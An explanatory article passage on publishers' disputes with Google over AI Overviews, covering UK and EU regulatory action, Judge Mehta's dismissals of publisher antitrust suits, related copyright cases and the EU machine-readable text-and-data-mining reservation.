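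News sites may have more to lose by opting out. NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results, found that Google put its Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview, instead of in their usual place, on 15.5% of the American trending-news results that had Top Stories and 17.46% of the British ones. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks a site that opts out will probably disappear from those headlines too. Search Engine Journal notes that Google hasn't confirmed this and that NewzDash didn't publish its sample sizes. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that opts out can lose placements that have nothing to do with AI, which is hard to reconcile with the CMA's insistence on a free choice.

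Google made the control available to some American accounts in July, although the CMA's rules didn't require that. At the end of the month, Google was still offering it to only some site owners.

Very few sites seem to have opted out at first. In Liu's count, a week after sites could leave, Overviews still cited nearly all the sites that block AI crawlers, whose owners object most strongly. Some owners may not have had the setting yet or known about it. Others may have been waiting for click figures, which Google's reports on its AI features still lacked in August.

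Two competition researchers, Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, predicted in spring 2026 that an opt-out from Overviews would be ineffective because it would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice. (Davies worked at Google until 2022.) They told the CMA that publishers needed mandatory licensing instead. Few publishers opted out early on, which fits their prediction, but could also mean that publishers find the links worth having.

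### The European Commission's investigation

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of YouTube videos and publishers' web pages for AI. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on the people who make this content, and whether it gives itself access to the content that rival AI developers can't get.

The CMA treated the Commission's investigation of Google as still open in June 2026, and said it would take account of developments abroad when it reviewed its own rules. EU competition cases have no legal deadline and often take years. Unlike the CMA, the Commission would have to show that Google had broken competition law before ordering it to change its behaviour. It could then also fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

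### The Helena ruling

American publishers had the same burden of proof, and they have so far failed to meet it. All three of their cases against Google went to Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington. Mehta had ruled in 2024, in a case brought by the US government, that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search. That ruling helped the publishers, but they still had to show that Google's conduct towards them was illegal and harmed them in a way antitrust law recognises.

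Two small newspaper companies brought the first case. Helena World Chronicle publishes two news websites in Arkansas. Emmerich Newspapers, based in Mississippi, publishes 25 print newspapers and 22 websites, according to *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026). The companies said they couldn't refuse Google because no other search engine sent them many readers. Emmerich's next largest sources of search visits were DuckDuckGo, with 0.17%, and Brave, with 0.15%.

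Mehta dismissed *Helena World Chronicle, LLC v. Google LLC* in the US District Court for the District of Columbia on 20 March 2026, before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Mehta therefore didn't decide whether AI Overviews took readers from the newspapers, but found that the claims would fail even if they did.

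The newspapers' main obstacle was a rule that a company can sue only over an injury it suffers in the market where competition has broken down. If a town has only one supermarket, shoppers overpay for eggs and a farmer sells fewer. The shoppers can sue over the lack of competition, but the farmer usually can't, because the farmer's loss is a side effect. The farmer might have a case if several supermarkets had conspired to pay farmers less. The newspapers described themselves as suppliers of content to search engines, which put them in the farmer's position. Their lost profits and licence fees were losses in publishing, not in search.

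The newspapers also described themselves as Google's customers, who bought search traffic with their articles. Mehta found no facts to support this. Google copies pages without giving money or visits in exchange, and publishers make pages available "in the hope" that people will click. Visits also could not be both what the newspapers bought and the payment they received for their content.

The newspapers' other claims had more obvious defects. To show that Google dominated online news, they gave it a 66% market share, calculated from total visits to 215 "news sites". The count included every visit to Google and YouTube, even to watch music videos, but left out visits through news apps. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The newspapers themselves had said that starting a news site was relatively easy, which counts against a monopoly.

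The newspapers also accused Google of tying, which requires two separate products and a buyer who must take the second to get the first. Mehta held that AI Overviews are a feature of Search because people don't demand them separately from search results, and that otherwise every kind of result on the page might be a separate product. In any case, the newspapers were supplying the second product, not buying it.

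The newspapers had asked the court, among other things, to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without being demoted in search. The CMA ordered much the same thing less than eleven weeks later, without having to decide whether Overviews were a separate product or whether a newspaper was a customer.

### Chegg and Penske Media

The study-help company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google separately in 2025. Their main theory, reciprocal dealing, fit the facts better. CJR, drawing on the antitrust scholar John Mark Newman, explains reciprocal dealing as requiring customers to provide something in return for a service. Here, publishers had to provide material for AI Overviews in order to appear in search. Mehta had described the arrangement in similar terms in the Helena opinion, as "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply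 of another".

A reciprocal deal requires an agreement, and Google's lawyers argued that neither company had alleged one with Google, according to Whitford (2025) in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*. At a hearing in the Penske case, they called the exchange of content for traffic a "vague historical course of dealing". Jason Kint, whose trade body represents publishers, was in the courtroom and thought Mehta was unconvinced, according to Search Engine Journal.

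But on 30 September 2026, Mehta dismissed both cases. The two companies had shown only that they expected Google to send them visits if they made their content free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote. "It is simply how a general search engine works" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed*).

Mehta found that the companies hadn't described an agreement, so they never reached the stage of having to prove one. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) is therefore imprecise in describing this as a failure to prove a formal agreement.

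The remaining claims failed too. 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, reports that the tying claim again lacked two separate products, and that the companies' definition of the market Google was supposedly trying to monopolise was too vague. Mehta didn't consider their claims under state law. Plaintiffs can usually take such claims to a state court when a federal judge leaves them undecided.

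For two decades, publishers let Google copy their pages because it sent them visitors, and both sides benefited enough that nobody needed a contract. Google has never guaranteed that it would crawl or rank a page, so Mehta had good grounds for ruling that it had made no promise. But Google has little reason to put its terms in writing when publishers can't realistically refuse them. If an unwritten exchange can't count as an agreement, the publishers who depend most on Google may find it hardest to challenge its demands. An appeal court could interpret this long pattern of conduct differently.

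According to Abu-Fadel's *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (2026), Judge Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google repurposes without paying. He added that antitrust law can't replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause, but he didn't say that Congress should act. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) concludes that the decision leaves open how publishers should be compensated.

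Legislation has its own risks, and a right to payment may do little for publishers if Google can respond by dropping their content. Spain's law on news aggregators led Google News to close there. An EU directive later gave press publishers a right to refuse or to ask for a fee, but Cohen and Davies told the CMA that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right.

### Appeals

Chegg and Penske could appeal the September ruling, normally within 30 days. Press reports in the first week of October mentioned no appeal, and neither company had commented by then. The newspapers in the Helena case had the same period to appeal, and it ended in April.

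Google's new control could also weaken a later lawsuit, because a publisher that can leave the AI features and stay in search will find it harder to argue that Google forces it to supply content for them, at least for the period since it got that choice. It could still seek damages for earlier years.

The government's own case against Google is further along. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. If the appeals court overturned the finding that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, publishers would lose the basis for their cases. A government victory would help them less than a loss would hurt them, because Mehta dismissed their claims for reasons that apply even if Google is a monopolist.

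### What is left to copyright law

Mehta's rulings apply antitrust law, which covers harm to competition, so they don't affect copyright claims. A copyright claim depends on whether a company used somebody's work without permission in a way the law forbids, and it doesn't require proof of an agreement or a market share.

An appeal court recently upheld Thomson Reuters's victory over Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to train a rival research tool. The ruling supports publishers' complaint that AI companies use their work to compete with them. But Ross's tool found court decisions for lawyers and didn't write answers, so the case offers only indirect guidance on AI Overviews.

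In November 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a claim by a group of news publishers that the AI company Cohere's summaries of their articles were similar enough to infringe copyright, even where they weren't word-for-word copies. The judge did not decide whether the summaries infringed. The claim depends on how much of an article's wording and structure, as opposed to its facts, a summary takes. A summary that follows an investigative article paragraph by paragraph is therefore much more likely to infringe than an answer giving the cooking time of an egg. Copyright may protect the publishers whose work is hardest to replace but do little for sites that answer common questions.

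### A file that objectors have reason to publish

European law gives even publishers who want nothing to do with AI a reason to put a machine-readable notice on their websites. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, which the directive calls text and data mining. Copyright owners can forbid this copying, except for scientific research, by reserving their rights. For content on the public web, the directive calls for doing so in an appropriate way, "such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

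A paragraph in a site's terms of service, written for human readers, may not be enough. A publisher can put its refusal in robots.txt, or use a standard designed for the purpose, which needs one line in the code of each page:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The "1" means the owner reserves the right to mine the text. PYMNTS has this tag on the page that reports Mehta's ruling. A site can also make the same statement for all its pages in a single file, and add a link to a licence for companies that want to pay.

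Unlike llms.txt, which helps software find things, such a file tells software what it may not do. It can't stop a crawler, but under the European rule, a public page that states no objection can generally be mined. A publisher that refuses on principle to write anything for AI systems may therefore be permitting them to mine its pages without meaning to.
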